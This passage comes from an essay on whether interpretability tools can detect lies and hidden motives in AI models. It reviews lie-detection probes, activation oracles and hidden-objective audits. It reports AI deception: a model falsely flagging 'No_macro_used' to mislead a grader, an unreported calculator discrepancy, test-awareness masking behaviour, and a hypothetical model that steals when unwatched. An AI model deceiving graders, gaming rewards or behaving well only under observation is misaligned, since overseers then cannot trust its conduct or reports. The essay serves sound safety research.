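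These figures are better than those for the polygraph, which at the strict threshold flagged 1,598 loyal employees to catch 8 spies. Mistakes also do less harm, since rereading 107 responses is much easier than investigating 1,606 people, and nobody's career is at stake. But a human reviewer can resolve a flag only if there is another way to check the answer. That is easy for a false claim about a city, but if the model has denied having a hidden goal, the reviewer may have no more evidence than the detector had.

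These rates may not transfer to real use. Cooney and colleagues set the false positive rate at 1 percent using replies to simple everyday requests, but real users also ask for fiction, sales pitches and computer programs that take hours to write. If the false positive rate in real use were 5 percent, the first detector would raise about 500 false alarms. The sensitivity was measured on lies that a prompt produced, and nobody knows how often models lie in ordinary use.

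### Nine questions from the polygraph review

The National Research Council expected people to develop many new lie-detection techniques after the polygraph and to oversell many of them. It warned that a good accuracy figure from one sample doesn't prove a method is valid in general. Its 2003 review ended with nine questions to ask about any new technique, and they apply to AI probes with little change.

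There is a plausible theory of why probes should work. A model that says one thing while representing another as true has to keep the two apart somehow, and a probe might detect this. The polygraph's theory is weaker, because honest people can be frightened too. But the theory behind probes covers only deliberate lies. Smith and his co-authors expect automatic deceptive responses to depend on separate mechanisms with nothing in common for a probe to find.

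The committee also asks whether deception reliably changes something the technique measures. Language models are easy to measure, and many show a detectable change when they lie on instruction. The evidence that trained lies also produce a detectable change is strong for the hidden-goal denials in the FAR.AI test and weak elsewhere.

Researchers know much less about the mechanism connecting a lie to the signal. A probe can classify lies accurately without showing how they arise. Marks and Tegmark came closest to an explanation when they changed a model's judgments by altering its activations, but their experiment doesn't explain what happens when a model asserts something it believes to be false.

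Researchers are almost certainly not yet using the best available procedures. The Apollo probe's code apparently set its threshold wrongly, and within months of Cooney and colleagues' test, the FAR.AI team reported a much stronger result using more training data and a larger probe. Poor results from older probes are therefore weak evidence about what better ones could do, but a probe already in use may not perform as well as those in the latest research.

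The committee wants to know what could make a truthful response look deceptive, and whether practitioners have a reasonable way to correct for such false positives. Fiction and role-play are known causes. Setting the threshold on everyday replies doesn't correct for them, because it doesn't show how often the probe will flag a short story. Natarajan and colleagues suggest training probes for particular kinds of deception. That helped with the aircraft spokesperson, but it requires a developer to know in advance what kind of lie to expect.

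False negatives are harder to assess, because nobody has a complete list of the lies a detector missed. Training that rewards a model for appearing honest can weaken a detector, even when the developer doesn't intend this. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their models against the detectors, so their results may overstate how well the detectors would work on a model that had such training. They also point out that a capable model might recognise a test and lie more obviously there than in real use.

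The committee asks whether a technique works the same way for everyone and in every situation, and probes so far do not. Cooney and colleagues had to train a new set of probes for each model, and all 13 of their model organisms came from two closely related models. Natarajan and colleagues made probes for 16 types of deception and tested every probe on examples of every type. The probe made for a type was among the three best at detecting it in only 8 of the 16 cases.

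The choice of question can also affect the result when a developer interrogates a model, even though a probe has no examiner whose manner might frighten an innocent person or whose suspicions might affect the scoring. The FAR.AI team monitored AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, by asking after each step whether they had done anything wrong. On long tasks, broad questions produced false alarms, so the team asked instead, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?" That works if the developer already suspects a hidden task. A developer with no particular suspicion has to ask broad questions, much like a security agency screening its staff.

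Finally, the committee asks whether another theory would explain the results equally well. Von Klinski and colleagues tested three alternatives, using cases where each would lead a probe to the wrong answer. To test whether a probe detects unlikely text, they gave a model examples that rewarded wrong answers, which made a false answer more likely than a true one. To test whether it tracks a character's beliefs, they told the model to play someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so. To test whether it detects disobedience, they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A new probe that the team trained partly on correct answers that break instructions passed all three, though the same team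 designed the probe and the tests.

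## Can a motive be read, and not only a lie?

A lie detector compares what a speaker says with what she believes, so even a perfect one would pass someone who is sincerely wrong about her own motive.

### Motives that people don't know they have

In the second section of the *Groundwork*, Kant argued that even the strictest self-examination never fully uncovers our hidden motives. Someone who makes a great sacrifice may find no reason for it except duty, but he can't be certain that self-love wasn't the real cause. A merchant with fair prices could therefore sincerely tell a customer that he cares about honesty, even if he would overcharge her as soon as it was safe.

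Psychologists later found experimental evidence that people misreport what determined their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking people to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice, and when asked, nearly everyone denied its influence, apparently sincerely. Position isn't a motive, though, and someone who sells secrets to pay off a debt probably knows why he is doing it.

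An AI model may likewise be unaware of a harmful goal, which is why Cooney and colleagues think it is important to look for goals directly. But they also suggest that the most dangerous models may have to know their goals. To carry out a complicated plan over many separate conversations without getting caught, a model would have to recognise its goal in each one, and a good lie detector could then catch it denying the plan. This argument doesn't apply to a model that does harm without any plan, such as one that flatters users because its training rewarded flattery.

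### Splitting activations into features

Researchers can train a probe for lying because they can produce labelled examples of lies. Finding a hidden goal is harder because they usually don't know which goal to look for, so they need a method that can find goals they hadn't thought of.

One such method is the sparse autoencoder, which represents each list of activations, *h*, as a sum of a few standard patterns called features:

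h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed list of numbers belonging to one feature, and each *a* is the strength of that feature in the activations. A computer learns the whole dictionary from a large amount of text, by adjusting it to reproduce the activations closely while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Suppose a model had only two activations and the dictionary contained the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activations (3, 3) could be three times the first feature plus three times the second, but a sparse autoencoder would favour three times (1, 1) because it uses only one feature.

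The features come without names, so researchers usually name each one by reading the passages where it is strongest and guessing what they have in common. They then check whether the name predicts where else the feature will be active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes naming as the slowest part of the process and the point where it becomes less reliable. The dictionary may also lack a feature for a goal that rarely came up in the training text.

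### Putting activations into words

Researchers have also trained language models to answer, in ordinary English, questions about another model's activations (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, *Activation Oracles*, 2025). To question such a model, called an activation oracle, they record activations from the model under study and add them to the oracle's own activations at marked places in a prompt, next to a question such as "Is this statement true?". The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions the studied model received, and many are about which words came just before or after the recorded activations.

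Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on 20 models, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Another test used models trained to give bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. Given the difference between a model's activations before and after this training, the oracle could identify risky financial advice as the subject even when the prompt had nothing to do with money. This shows what the training changed, but not what the model is trying to achieve.

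In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) judged about half of the oracle answers in one test to be vague or generic. They also suspected that an oracle often just reconstructs the nearby text and answers from that. To check, they took 54 fragments of reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", that could follow either a complete maths problem or one with essential information missing. The words were the same after both kinds of problem, but the model's internal state should have differed. The oracle gave the same classification either way for 53 of the 54 fragments.

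An oracle can also answer from information it already contains rather than from the activations it receives. Jakkli and colleagues asked one whether a Chinese model was hiding information about politically sensitive events. The oracle was built from the same model, so it already contained information about the events, and it sometimes revealed more without the activations than with them.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) reply in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some of the poor results come from bad scoring. On one test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the oracle almost always answered "no" and so was right only half the time. But how strongly it leaned towards "yes" or "no" still separated sycophantic cases from the others, with an accuracy index of 0.83. Bad scoring can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Jakkli and colleagues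 had measured the same index on their own sycophancy test and found only 0.60.

Bauer and colleagues also asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept only the answers that came up at least eight times. This raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 percent but left an answer for only about a fifth of the cases. They say that even their improved oracles hallucinate frequently. Asking the oracle how sure it is doesn't solve the problem, since *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that its stated confidence barely predicts whether it is right. An oracle's failure to mention a goal also doesn't show that the goal is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an activation can represent a concept that the oracle can't put into words.

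Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method at Anthropic that doesn't require anyone to ask the right question. It uses two language models. One turns a list of activations into a few paragraphs of English. The other sees only the English and tries to reproduce the original numbers. Training rewards the pair for making the difference as small as possible:

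‖h − ĥ‖²

Here *h* is the original list and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. The formula squares the difference between each pair of numbers and adds up the results. In theory, if the description leaves out something important, the second model will reproduce the activations badly. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

The formula doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep it readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries of text. The descriptions still contain many false details. When the text was about Korean historical records, for instance, a description named a chronicle that wasn't in the text. The general themes were more reliable than the details, and claims that recurred from one token to the next were more likely to be true. *Train the Model, Not the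 Reader* (2026) examines what a good reconstruction score shows about each claim in a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

Descriptions of a model's activations contain information that is hard to get by asking the model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used texts that included English essays by writers with nine different native languages. Researchers asked a model about hidden attributes of the texts, such as the writer's native language, in 32 wordings. For almost every wording, the model answered more accurately when it read descriptions of its activations than when it read the text itself.

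### Changing what a model expects to gain

A description may be accurate but unrelated to why the model acted. Researchers can test for a causal connection by changing the model's activations, a technique called steering. Marks and Tegmark did this with true and false statements.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. A user asked it for a random odd number, but the instructions above the request included a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus always gave an odd number without that line, but with it, Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Descriptions of its activations, however, indicated that it had detected that even numbers would be rewarded.

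The researchers then edited the descriptions, replacing "reward" with "penalty", and used the second of their two models to turn the original and edited versions back into activations. They added the difference between the two to Opus's activations at one point in the prompt. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change.

This experiment comes closer to revealing a motive than any description could. The edit changed what Opus expected would be rewarded, which should not affect a model indifferent to reward. But Opus may have treated the line of code as a hint about what the developer wanted, in which case it was following instructions rather than seeking reward. The researchers also found that its behaviour on this prompt was brittle.

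### A model with a hidden objective

The best-known attempt to find a hidden goal was a blind audit at Anthropic. Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret goal and challenged teams of researchers to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

The goal concerned reward models, programs that developers use in training to score a language model's answers. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later repeated the audit, the model first read invented documents about a study, supposedly from Oxford, which claimed that all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes and against advice to see a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. Marks and colleagues found that it also acted on preferences they had left out of this second stage. That is good evidence of a general goal, since a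 collection of separate habits wouldn't have extended to new cases.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which made the difference.

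Later work suggests it was mostly the data. Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same text as the suspect model, but failed when the autoencoder's training text left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked largely as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents, which a developer could do directly without looking at any activations.

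Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried their own method on the same model. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations identified the cause of its behaviour even without the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions linking it to "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the chocolate to the medical advice.

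This is the strongest evidence so far that a model's internals alone can lead an auditor to a hidden goal, but the result has two limitations. First, the method worked on activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had already located a relevant feature. When the researchers used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. Second, the describing model started as a copy of the audited model, so it had also been trained on the invented documents, and its descriptions may have drawn on what it learned from them as well as on the activations.

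Under the scoring rule, an agent succeeded if it showed that the model knew its odd behaviours matched documented flaws in reward models. But a model could know this without acting to get a high score, just as a clerk can know that arriving early impresses her boss and yet arrive early only to avoid the traffic.

Descriptions weren't always the most useful tool either. Agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, did well without descriptions. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they expected the problem to come from the later stages and mostly searched there.

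### Fifty-six more models

Testing one model can't show how well auditing methods work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

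The agent could always talk to the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with some of the additional tools. For the middle three, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and collected the results.

| Additional tool | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue ordinary text outside a chat | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
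| Supplying the first words of the model's answer | No | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't use the models' internals. Tools that did, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and had weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse on average with these tools than with conversation alone.

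Steering towards honesty did so badly partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false admissions. Interrogators face a similar danger when human suspects confess falsely under pressure.

Sometimes the internals contained a useful clue that the agent didn't follow. One model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that worked only for the expected tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In other cases the clue was enough. When the hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs with each of two tools that used no internals.

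These results are better evidence about finding hidden behaviour than about finding hidden motives. Most of the 14 descriptions concern what a model does, such as flattering users or growing more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The agent could succeed by guessing that a model flatters everyone, without knowing why. The models may also be easier to investigate than one that acquired a goal during ordinary training, because narrow training like theirs tends to leave recognisable traces in the activations.

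### What Anthropic found in its own models

Anthropic has also used these methods on models it was preparing to release, in which nobody had planted a goal for the auditors to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several results from audits of Opus 4.6 and a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

In one training task, Mythos Preview had to write a program without using macros, which are a kind of shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line, without explanation, that set a value called "No_macro_used" to true. Descriptions of its activations characterized the line as a way to mislead a presumed grader. The false line was suspicious on its own, but the descriptions supplied a possible motive.

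Internal evidence can also make a model look less guilty. Auditors gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions did refer to deception, but only at the point where Opus gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Opus had noticed the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. They then used another method to trace which features had influenced the answer, and found that Opus had worked out 491 before using the calculator and had relied on its own result more than the calculator's.

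A third case is like that of Kant's merchant. In a safety test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was about to shut it down was having an affair. It didn't blackmail him, and it never mentioned in its written reasoning that the situation might be a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If Opus refrained only because it suspected a test, its good conduct is weak evidence of what it would do in a real case.

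The researchers looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested by checking descriptions at 50 points in each response across 16 sets of tests. In 10 of the sets, more than 5 percent of responses showed these signs, and in 7 of those 10 the model never expressed the suspicion in writing. Only two of 50 real coding sessions showed them, both conversations about designing tests. When the researchers rewrote test questions to look more realistic, the signs became less frequent or stayed the same. This supports the view that the descriptions track something real, though the researchers caution that the percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test.

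However, Opus's suspicion that it was being tested is a belief rather than a motive, and Opus may have had other reasons for not blackmailing the engineer. The suspicion would explain its restraint only if Opus behaved differently without it.

### When does an internal pattern count as a motive?

Researchers need a standard for deciding whether they have found a goal or only something that resembles one. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for beliefs: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A pattern can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. With some changes, the requirements also work for goals.

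Accuracy means that the beliefs researchers read from the pattern should mostly be true on subjects the model knows well. Goals can't be true or false, since a person who wants peace during a war isn't mistaken. The nearest equivalent is to check the method on models whose goals are already known. But as with truth, several explanations may fit the same evidence. A model that adds chocolate to recipes may want a high score, want to please the user, or just be imitating the documents it read.

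Beliefs are coherent if they fit together and don't change when someone rewords the question. If a model's goals are coherent and it prefers one outcome to a second, and the second to a third, it should also prefer the first to the third. But coherence is a weak test by itself, because a model playing a villain in a story could have perfectly coherent goals that all belong to the character.

Uniformity means the same pattern should work across different subjects. The chocolate feature fails this test because it is only about recipes. A feature for pleasing reward models would pass if it was active whenever the model exploited one, whether in a recipe or in medical advice. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement that depends partly on the available tools. A model might pursue one goal through different patterns in different subjects, which would make the goal harder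 to find but no less dangerous.

Use means that the model relies on the pattern, in an appropriate way, to decide what to write. This is the most important requirement for a motive and the hardest to test. As Herrmann and Levinstein observe, true beliefs are equally useful to a model that wants to inform people and one that wants to deceive them. A model's output depends on both its beliefs and its goals, so a researcher has to change one and keep the other fixed. Suppose researchers convince the model in the audit that reward models now give high scores for cinnamon instead of chocolate. If it wants high scores, it should start adding cinnamon, but if it only has a habit of adding chocolate, it should keep adding chocolate. The experiment with odd and even numbers was a simple version of this test.

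Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must be stable over time, but goals probably must be, because a passing goal reveals little about an agent's character. A language model normally begins each conversation in the same state, and a goal might come from a single prompt and disappear afterwards. The descriptions of Mythos Preview's activations concern one response to one task. To show that it had a lasting wish to fool graders, researchers would need to find the same pattern, with the same effect, across many different tasks.

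### Is a motive inside the agent at all?

All of these methods assume that a motive is an inner state that researchers could in principle locate. Some philosophers deny this. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that a motive is a tendency to act in certain ways, not a hidden event that comes before the action. When a stone breaks a window, the impact is an event, but the brittleness of the glass is its tendency to break if struck. Similarly, to say that a man boasts out of vanity is to say that he tends to seek admiration whenever he gets the chance.

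Daniel Dennett took a related view in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He argued that people often predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and that if this works reliably, the thing really does have those beliefs and desires, whatever its internal machinery. On this view, the conduct of the model in the hidden-objective audit was the best evidence about it. One could correctly predict what it would do in cases nobody had trained it on by supposing that it wanted to please reward models.

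On Ryle's view, a motive depends on what an agent would do as well as what it has done. Kant's merchant and a merchant who cares about honesty may have charged the same prices all their lives, but only Kant's merchant would overcharge a stranger if he were sure of getting away with it. A follower of Ryle can therefore say that the two have different motives without claiming to find anything inside them. But nobody can observe everything an agent would do, least of all what it would do if it were certain that nobody was watching.

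A model's internals could help here even if Ryle was right. An engineer who knows how the structure of glass affects its strength can tell that a window is brittle without breaking it. Similarly, researchers might predict from a model's activations how it would behave in a situation they cannot stage. But engineers learned which structures are brittle by breaking a lot of glass, and researchers would likewise have to study many models whose behavior they already knew in a wide range of conditions. So far, they have mostly had models with goals they planted themselves.

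Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require an inner representation. They look for one anyway because researchers have much better access to a model's internals than to a person's, and much less behaviour to study. They made this argument when language models mostly answered questions. AI agents that work on long tasks now provide far more behaviour, so the second reason is now weaker.

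The two views differ on whether a model has a motive if it consistently pursues a goal but has no single internal pattern for it. Someone who thinks of motives as inner states with a location might say it doesn't, while Ryle and Dennett would say it does. Such a model could easily exist, since researchers who removed one direction linked to deception from a model's activations could often find another. A developer who searched inside such a model for the goal might find nothing, even though the goal was obvious from the model's behavior.

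## Does access to the internals settle whether to judge an AI by conduct or by character?

Suppose a company is choosing between two AI models, Steady and Wary, to pay its suppliers. Steady pays only genuine invoices, whether or not it thinks anyone is checking. Wary does the same while it thinks someone is checking, but it would divert some of the money if it were sure nobody would notice. The company gives each model 10,000 test invoices. Both handle every one correctly and say they would never steal.

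More tests might not separate them. If only one test in 100,000 were realistic enough to convince Wary that it was alone, Wary would have a 90 percent chance of passing all 10,000 tests. The two models do differ in conduct, but only in circumstances the company hasn't managed to create. As a reader commented on Neel Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), two models that gave the same safe results on every possible input would pose no problem.

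Access to the internals could reveal the difference between Steady and Wary before any money went missing, which would tell the company more than an employer can learn about a human bookkeeper. But the company would still need evidence about conduct to interpret its readings, and it would still have to decide which motives it could accept.

### What an inspector would have to find

An inspector might start by looking for signs that a model suspects a test. Anthropic's researchers found such signs in Claude Opus 4.6 even when the model never wrote that it suspected one. Finding them wouldn't be enough here, because Steady may notice tests too, just as an honest bookkeeper knows when the auditors are in the building. The inspector needs to know whether the suspicion changes what the model does with the money.

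To find out, she could locate the pattern of activations that represents being watched, weaken it, and give each model some invoices that would be easy to exploit. These invented figures show what a clear result would look like:

| Thefts in 100 runs | No change | "Being watched" pattern weakened | Unrelated pattern weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wary | 0 | 60 | 1 |

The last column is a control, since any tampering with activations might make a model behave oddly. The control makes almost no difference here, so Wary's 60 thefts probably have something to do with whether it thinks anyone is watching.

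Developers have begun to run experiments of this kind. In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda drew on Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being tested, where simple steering worked better than complex methods.

The inspector in the example still learns about Wary by seeing what it does. Access to the internals helps because it lets her create a situation that 10,000 ordinary tests did not.

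### The case for looking inside

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a prominent case for this kind of inspection in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote mainly about mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes as seeking to explain the mechanisms by which a model works. Developers already question and test their models, but Amodei argued that this is unreliable when they are looking for deceit. He compared it to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer might be informative, but nobody should rely on it.

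Amodei wanted an equivalent of an MRI scan for AI models, one very likely to find many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model to diagnose a fault, fix it, and scan again to see whether the fix had worked, much as doctors do with patients.

Wary's readiness to steal must come from something in its weights, whether or not anything has ever triggered it. In a checkup like this, an inspector who understood the weights well enough could in principle find that readiness without happening on a test that triggers it. Unlike a polygraph examiner, whose suspect can refuse the test, the inspector wouldn't need Wary's cooperation, because a model can't stop its developer from copying its activations.

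Researchers can also alter what they find inside a model and see how its behavior changes. When Anthropic amplified, in a version of Claude, a feature that represented the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Internals are also easier to trust because developers put less pressure on them. Training rewards a model for what it writes, so a model that would behave badly may still learn to write reassuring things. Amodei compared interpretability to a test set, the examples that researchers keep out of training so that they can check what a model has learned. He warned developers against training a model directly on interpretability readings. He also thought they shouldn't consult the readings too often while adjusting the training, because information about the test would gradually leak into the model. This implies that a company could ruin its best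 evidence about Wary by using it to correct Wary. If the company penalised Wary whenever the scan looked bad, Wary might stop stealing, or it might keep stealing and learn to pass the scan.

Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability could reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. The company had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case Anthropic had found 3 percent of them at most.

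*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the best later defence of this programme, compares behavioural testing to a crude way of fixing software, in which a programmer makes a faulty program print messages as it runs and guesses from them what is going wrong. Each attempt reveals only a little, and the overall picture can mislead. A debugger shows what the program is doing at each step, so the programmer may suddenly notice several wrong assumptions at once. An inspector with a debugger for Wary could look for the step at which it checks for an audience before choosing a bank account, instead of guessing from thousands of invoices.

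The essay's other argument is that developers who know why a safety method works can better predict which changes will break it. If the company knew only that Wary had stopped stealing after some extra training, it would not know when the stealing might start again.

This kind of understanding has progressed. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, a type of model component, to explain one simple behaviour. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, newer work explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with only half a dozen neurons and attention channels, which are much smaller parts. But the newer work used models trained from scratch to be easier to interpret, and the essay concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding. A commenter also objected that a complete answer about a model requires showing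 that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates it. That would make Steady especially hard to clear, because the inspector would have to rule out a tendency to steal in every part of the model.

### Readings get their meaning from conduct

Inspection may also run into the old difficulties in a new form. Activations come without labels, and most of the evidence about what they mean comes from what models say and do. Since Wary's conduct in testing doesn't reveal its motives, the inspector has to assume that a pattern means the same thing in Wary as it did in models whose conduct revealed theirs.

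Doctors make a similar assumption when they validate a blood test on people with symptoms and then use it to find the disease in people without them. They trust the test because of earlier patients' symptoms, but it can still reveal something about a new patient that his own symptoms don't. A detector validated on other models' conduct could likewise expose Wary, even though Wary's record is spotless. This is a good reply as long as the hidden condition resembles the visible one. A detector might fail if a model that never gives itself away worked differently from one that sometimes does, just as a blood test would fail if the disease worked differently in people without symptoms.

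Researchers can also build a model like Wary themselves, by training it to steal when it is alone. They then know something about it that its test record doesn't show. Cooney and colleagues count knowledge of how someone trained or prompted a model as a separate kind of evidence about its beliefs, alongside its behaviour and its internals. They don't claim that any of these is sufficient by itself. The training might have produced a reflex instead of a plan, and the obvious way to find out is to see what the model does in new situations, which means relying on conduct again.

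Models built for research may also be too easy to read, because their makers can use only models that reveal the hidden belief somewhere. Cooney and colleagues suspect that a belief one method can detect may be easier for other methods to detect. They also note that research teams have much less computing power and data than the developers of the most advanced models, so their tests may underestimate how hard it would be to catch a lie that arose in ordinary training. Model organisms therefore weaken the objection considerably but don't remove it. An inspector who has found the flaw planted in 50 versions of Wary has good evidence that her method works on planted flaws and some evidence that it would work on others.

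### The same pattern can fit several motives

If the steering experiment comes out as in the table, the inspector knows that Wary steals when she weakens the pattern, but not why. Wary may want the money for some purpose. It may have concluded that an unwatched account was part of a game and that the money wasn't real. Or it may be continuing a familiar kind of story in which unguarded money tends to disappear.

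Steering can also create a tendency instead of revealing one. Steering made Claude obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge, but that was no evidence that the unsteered model had the same obsession. If the inspector pushes Wary's activations far enough from their usual values, Wary may do things it would never do without steering.

She can answer much of this with more experiments. To check that steering hasn't put Wary into an artificial state, she could induce the same belief in an ordinary way, perhaps with a convincing message that the monitoring system is down for the night. If Wary steals about as often after the message as after the steering, the tendency is probably its own. She could then change where the money would go. A model that wanted the money for a purpose should stop stealing when the money could no longer serve that purpose, whereas one that was playing out a story might steal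 anyway. Telling Wary that the money is real, and finding some sign in its activations that it believes this, would help to rule out the possibility that it is playing out a story.

Experiments like these can rule out explanations one by one, though the inspector can never be sure she has thought of them all. How many she needs to rule out depends on the decision. To keep Wary away from the bank account, the company only has to know that it steals when it thinks nobody is watching. The reason matters if the company wants to retrain Wary or predict what it would do with something other than money.

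### A motive found today has to predict conduct tomorrow

Even a correct reading of the model's motives covers only the situations the inspector examined. The company may first let Steady pay small invoices and later give it control of the firm's reserves. An inspector who clears Steady for the reserves because its motives look sound on small invoices also needs a theory of why those motives would stay the same when much more is at stake. People who vet job applicants make a similar inference when they treat past drug use as a sign that someone will reveal secrets, and the National Research Council found no explicit statement of a plausible theory to support it.

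A model's weights don't change unless someone changes them, so a developer can save an exact copy of the model that passed inspection and deploy it. This is a great advantage over vetting recruits, because someone who passes at 25 may have debts, grievances and a different outlook at 35.

However, a developer may want its model to keep learning while in use. In the discussion of Nanda's essay, one reader worried that this would quickly make any interpretation out of date. Another participant replied that occasional retraining should break the tools only if it used a sizeable fraction of the computing power used to train the model, or if someone was deliberately trying to break them. If a model learned continuously, the participant argued, its developer would already be spending so much that it could also afford to update the interpretability tools regularly. That seems a reasonable answer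 for a company willing to pay for repeated inspections.

Frozen weights don't settle the matter either, because what a model does also depends on the text it reads. An agent that has worked on the company's accounts for a month has read thousands of emails and written itself many notes. One of those emails might activate some part of the model for the first time. The inspector may not have examined that part, even though the weights haven't changed since her inspection.

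Evidence about motives may still predict future behavior better than a short record of conduct. Cooney and colleagues point out that a single dangerous action can be hard to distinguish from a mistake that is unlikely to happen again. If Steady once paid the wrong account, the company would want to know whether Steady had misread a number or meant to send the money there. Evidence that Steady also had a harmful goal would be a stronger reason to expect another attempt than the wrong payment alone.

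### Someone has to decide which motives are acceptable

Suppose the inspector can read motives perfectly and finds that Steady pays honestly because it wants to please the company's managers. The managers may be delighted, but the shareholders may ask whether Steady would also help the managers hide a loss. If Steady instead cared most about the suppliers, it might refuse to delay a payment when the company had every right to delay it. Even a perfect reading of Steady's motives would not settle which motive the company ought to prefer. The National Research Council found a milder form of this problem in human vetting, where agencies had no settled view of what a screening polygraph was supposed to detect.

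One reader of Nanda's essay gave the example of a child whose mother takes him to the dentist. His wishes conflict with hers, and she may even lie to him, but that doesn't show she is wronging him. The reader thought people would face the same difficulty with an AI much more intelligent than they were. They might detect that its aims differed from theirs without being able to tell what that meant. Another reader pointed out that a model might hurt people without any hostility, because it was trying too hard to carry out an instruction, so an inspector who searched it for malice would find nothing.

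But this is not an argument for judging by conduct alone, because companies and governments also have to decide which conduct is acceptable. Many cases are also easy. The company can reject Wary without a theory of ethics. Another commenter thought much of the value of interpretability lay in clarifying the concepts people care about, which might help with the harder cases.

Like Velleman's second shopkeeper, a model might have a bad motive that something else in it always outweighs. If the company judged models by their motives, it would have to decide whether to reject such a model, a question that doesn't arise when judging by conduct. People who agreed about every fact could still disagree about the answer.

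### Nanda's case for imperfect tools

Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and even the only one. He reasoned that a deceptive model could give whatever answers people wanted, but that faking its internal processes would be much harder. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he explains why he changed his mind. He still accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but he thinks people who reject them for that reason have not held interpretability to the same standard.

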